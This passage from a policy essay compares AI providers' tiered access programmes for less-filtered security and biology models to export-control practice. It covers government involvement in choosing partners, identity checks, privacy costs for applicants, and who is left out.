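| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of past testing work and background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | The same |
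| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same, plus authority to test critical systems; the US government takes part in the review | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity and intended work; a security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some models | Normal logs, unless the customer has ZDR |
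| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation's security skills and planned work | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and a specialised security model | The same; GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR also needs Private Safety Processing |
| OpenAI, biology access | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and controls on insiders | General models for approved biology | Depends on the customer's contract |
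| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and labs at US universities | The organisation or lab, and its research plans | Life-science models | Depends on the contract, with stricter monitoring for Discovery |

### The government's part in choosing partners

The US government has influenced these lists both formally and informally. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that when the White House intervened over access to Mythos, no law backed its request and it had no fixed threshold for making one, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. The article quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

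The letter of 26 June was formal but hardly more transparent. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as preparing to restore Mythos 5 to "the approved set of providers". Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest US firms, would get it, and that the administration hadn't publicly explained how it was choosing them.

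OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government asked the company to start with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company hadn't expected terms as severe as the government approving each customer, and it launched with around 20 partners. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

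According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. By contrast, export officials publish most of the rules they apply. A company left off the June list couldn't know whether it had fallen short of a standard or had not been considered.

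### Applying the tools of export control

Identity checks carry over easily, but they don't always establish whether US law treats an applicant as a foreign person. Anthropic accepts a passport, a driving licence or a national identity card. Most driving licences don't state citizenship, and no foreign passport shows whether its holder has a green card. When a company applies, Anthropic verifies the company and the employee who submits the form, but relies on the employer to vouch for the other users.

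An exporter also asks what the buyer will do with the goods. An AI provider can likewise ask applicants to describe their work, and OpenAI requires a biology applicant's purpose to fit the mission of the applicant's institution. A provider can check such a description far better than an exporter can, because it can compare the description with the prompts, while a company that ships a machine tool abroad rarely sees what the buyer makes with it.

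A user's stated purpose is a poor basis for granting access when the same answer serves both attack and defence. Suppose the turbine manufacturer's security team gets approval to test its own systems and finds the flaw in its grinding-machine software. The team has done what it said it would, but an attacker could use the result too. The provider can confirm that the prompts match the stated purpose, but it can't confirm what the team does with the answer.

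Approval to use a model resembles an export licence in form, since it covers a particular organisation and tier, and sometimes a named team. But a licence to share a drawing covers only what is in the drawing, while approval to use a model covers questions nobody has thought of yet. Providers partly solve this by leaving some filters on. They also keep the power to withdraw approval, which Anthropic can do "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An export licence holder, by contrast, can appeal to an agency with published procedures.

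Licence exceptions are the part of export law that providers could copy most usefully. An exporter who meets an exception's written conditions can go ahead without applying for a licence. Providers do something similar for low-risk work. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone use its public models to review code and patch known flaws. Providers could extend this by stating conditions under which, say, an accredited hospital laboratory would qualify automatically.

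*Control plans* also transfer well, because a customer knows its own staff better than the provider does. Red Team applicants must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. They may add only people on the team named in the application. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The weakness of this approach is that the provider relies largely on the applicant's own assurances.

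Using a model leaves a much better audit trail than using a drawing, at least briefly. US exporters must generally keep their records for five years, but providers by default keep ordinary prompts for about a month. An official who suspected in December that an approved user had asked for something dangerous in August would probably find the account details and any flagged conversations, but not the user's other conversations. Under these schemes, no outsider routinely checks whom the provider let in or why it turned someone down, apart from the government's part in Specialized Access reviews.

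*Self-reporting* has changed the most in the transfer. OpenAI's biology contract requires the customer to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The Commerce Department reduces penalties to encourage companies to report their mistakes, but OpenAI's contract promises no such reduction. It lets OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund, and makes the customer cover third-party claims arising from breaches of the terms. A laboratory manager who discovers that a student shared a login therefore has a good reason not to report it, despite having a duty to do so. Providers could easily fix this by promising to restore access quickly to customers who report honestly.

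### A control plan for the laboratory's own staff

Just Security proposes that laboratories adopt technology control plans, as universities and defence companies do, to prevent deemed exports to foreign employees who use unreleased models. These plans would include logs of all internal model use, staff screening, digital and physical security, training in export rules and regular audits. The article argues that this would greatly reduce the risk without excluding the foreign specialists on whom American laboratories depend.

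The proposal is good, and easier to carry out than nationality checks on the public. But an ordinary control plan starts with a list of controlled documents, and a laboratory can't list in advance what a new model might output. The plan would have to restrict subjects instead of files. For example, staff could use the unreleased model freely, but a filter would block questions about munitions from anyone who is neither a US person nor licensed. A small cleared team would test the model without that filter.

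This would still affect some research, because safety researchers need to see what a model does with its filters off, and some of the people best qualified to do that are foreign. Logging every internal prompt would also give managers a detailed record of their researchers' ideas, so the plan should limit who can read the logs and for what purpose.

The first June letter, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, shows why laboratories might want such a plan. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, the same theory could require licences for foreign employees who build or maintain AI infrastructure, inside or outside the United States. A laboratory with good logs and a written plan could offer them to officials in the first phone call.

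### Three applicants

A security engineer at a regional electricity company wants help deciding which of several hundred reported flaws in the company's software matter. The engineer can't apply on the company's behalf, because Anthropic accepts only one application per organisation, and it must come from an owner or administrator of the account. The administrator verifies their own identity and the business, and describes the security team's work. The company must also confirm that it requires a second proof of identity at login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it must use a phishing-resistant login method and stop using long-lived keys.

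Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and that tier should be enough here. Running a power company doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access. If the engineer later wants to simulate an attack on the grid's control systems, the company must show that it has authority to test them and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let it do. The US government takes part in that review, which has no target date. If the company uses Amazon Bedrock, it can currently join the programme only with a retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged prompts that Anthropic otherwise requires.

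A Canadian postdoc at a US university is designing a vaccine and keeps running into refusals. Anthropic's programme won't help because it adjusts only the security filters. To get access to GPT-Rosalind, the head of the laboratory applies through an academic plan, or the university uses its own agreement if it has one. The postdoc then gets access as a member of the approved laboratory. A university email address isn't enough, and approval for one laboratory doesn't cover others.

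OpenAI's description of GPT-Rosalind ties access to the institution and doesn't mention citizenship. The academic plan covers only laboratories at US universities, so if the postdoc moved to a university in Montreal, that university would need its own business agreement with OpenAI before the postdoc could use the model for the same research. Under the June letter, by contrast, the postdoc was a foreign person who needed a licence even while working in the United States, but an American colleague in Montreal wouldn't have needed one.

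The third applicant has an email address and a paid subscription but doesn't want to say who they are. They can use the public models with the normal filters, and the provider still applies its retention and safety checks to what they type. They can't get the relaxed filters without identifying themselves. Most of these people probably have harmless reasons for staying anonymous, and some may be good security researchers who work under a pseudonym. But the provider can't distinguish them from a criminal with the same kind of account, so it is reasonable to keep the normal filters on. Refusing them the public models as well would be much harder to defend, though that is in effect what happened on 12 June, when Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

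### What applicants have to reveal

Access checks also require people to disclose information, which for some applicants may be more sensitive than anything they would type into the model. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, which the contractor Persona collects and holds. Anthropic doesn't store the images but can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. It doesn't train models on the data, and says it shares the data with nobody else unless valid legal process requires it. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were already worried that the companies would store their data or use it for other purposes.

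Organisations reveal more in their applications. An in-house red team may support its application with a redacted report of an earlier test, which can show how somebody got into the company's network even with names removed. A company seeking Specialized Access has to describe the attacks it can't carry out at the tier below, so its application partly reveals its plans. A biotechnology firm that describes its research to OpenAI is disclosing it to a company that sells models for drug discovery.

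Anthropic's security programme retains prompts by default, so the company can connect a verified person and their stated purpose to a month of detailed questions. An attacker who stole those records would have a list of people who test critical systems, with some indication of which systems have problems.

Applicants learn much less about the provider's decision. OpenAI says that when an individual fails its check, support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. The company also found a fault in its verification process and removed the affected Blue accounts, whose owners had to verify again and might not get access back.

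Providers could reduce the exposure by having an independent checker look at an applicant's passport and professional certificate, then report only that the applicant is an adult and a qualified tester. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona partly does this. Disclosing prompts is harder to avoid, because the provider wants to see how people use the less restricted model, but if customers stored the prompts themselves, the provider would at least not hold a copy.

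### Who gets left out, and who gets in anyway

One objection is that checks are pointless if a foreign company offers an equally capable model without them. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. It replies that a head start is worth having, because each flaw defenders fix before attackers get similar tools leaves them permanently better off. The first 10,000 flaws found were a good start, but Anthropic now says the bottleneck is verifying and patching them.

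That argument justifies a delay, so access should widen as rivals catch up. Anthropic has moved in this direction by opening Mythos to verified individuals. US export rules have a formal version of the idea. Just Security notes that BIS can loosen a control when comparable items are available abroad, but it does so item by item, which is a poor fit for a model that can answer questions on hundreds of controlled subjects. Neither laboratory has published a rule for when it would drop a check. I expect the case for strict checks to last longer in biology, where fewer people can act on an answer and society can't simply install a patch.

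Foreign researchers have a fair complaint. The academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is limited to US universities, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. In the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user also wrote that biology access seemed to be available only in the United States, or difficult for individuals to get. A single forum post is weak evidence, and OpenAI's form lists no such country restriction, though it does require an organisation. Glasswing shows that a provider can vet organisations in many countries. Laboratories abroad may be harder to verify, which is a good reason for a slower review but a poor reason to offer no route to access.

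Stolen accounts are probably a greater risk than false identities. Suppose 10,000 people apply for the lowest tier and ten of them intend harm. An identity check that stops nine of those ten and wrongly rejects one in twenty honest applicants would let in one attacker and turn away about 500 researchers. If 200 organisations each filled 75 Red Team seats and thieves took over one account in a thousand each year, they would get 15 accounts a year that had already passed every check. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that requiring security keys and short-lived passwords does more good than improving the selfie check.

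The last complaint is that the schemes favour large companies, and the June lists give it some support. Glasswing's launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, and a small security firm couldn't buy a tool that its biggest rivals were using. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software the most people depend on, and these are mostly large. It has since opened a route for smaller testing firms. The requirements are modest: a year-old business registration, public information about the firm's services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report or client reference. A new company can qualify sooner if it has credit for finding a published flaw.

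Small firms that buy their security software still have less access to these models. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for security products that let customers prompt the relaxed model themselves, and OpenAI bars Daybreak users from passing access on to customers. A bank with its own security team can use the models directly, but a shop that buys security software from a small supplier has to wait until the model provider approves a product built on them.
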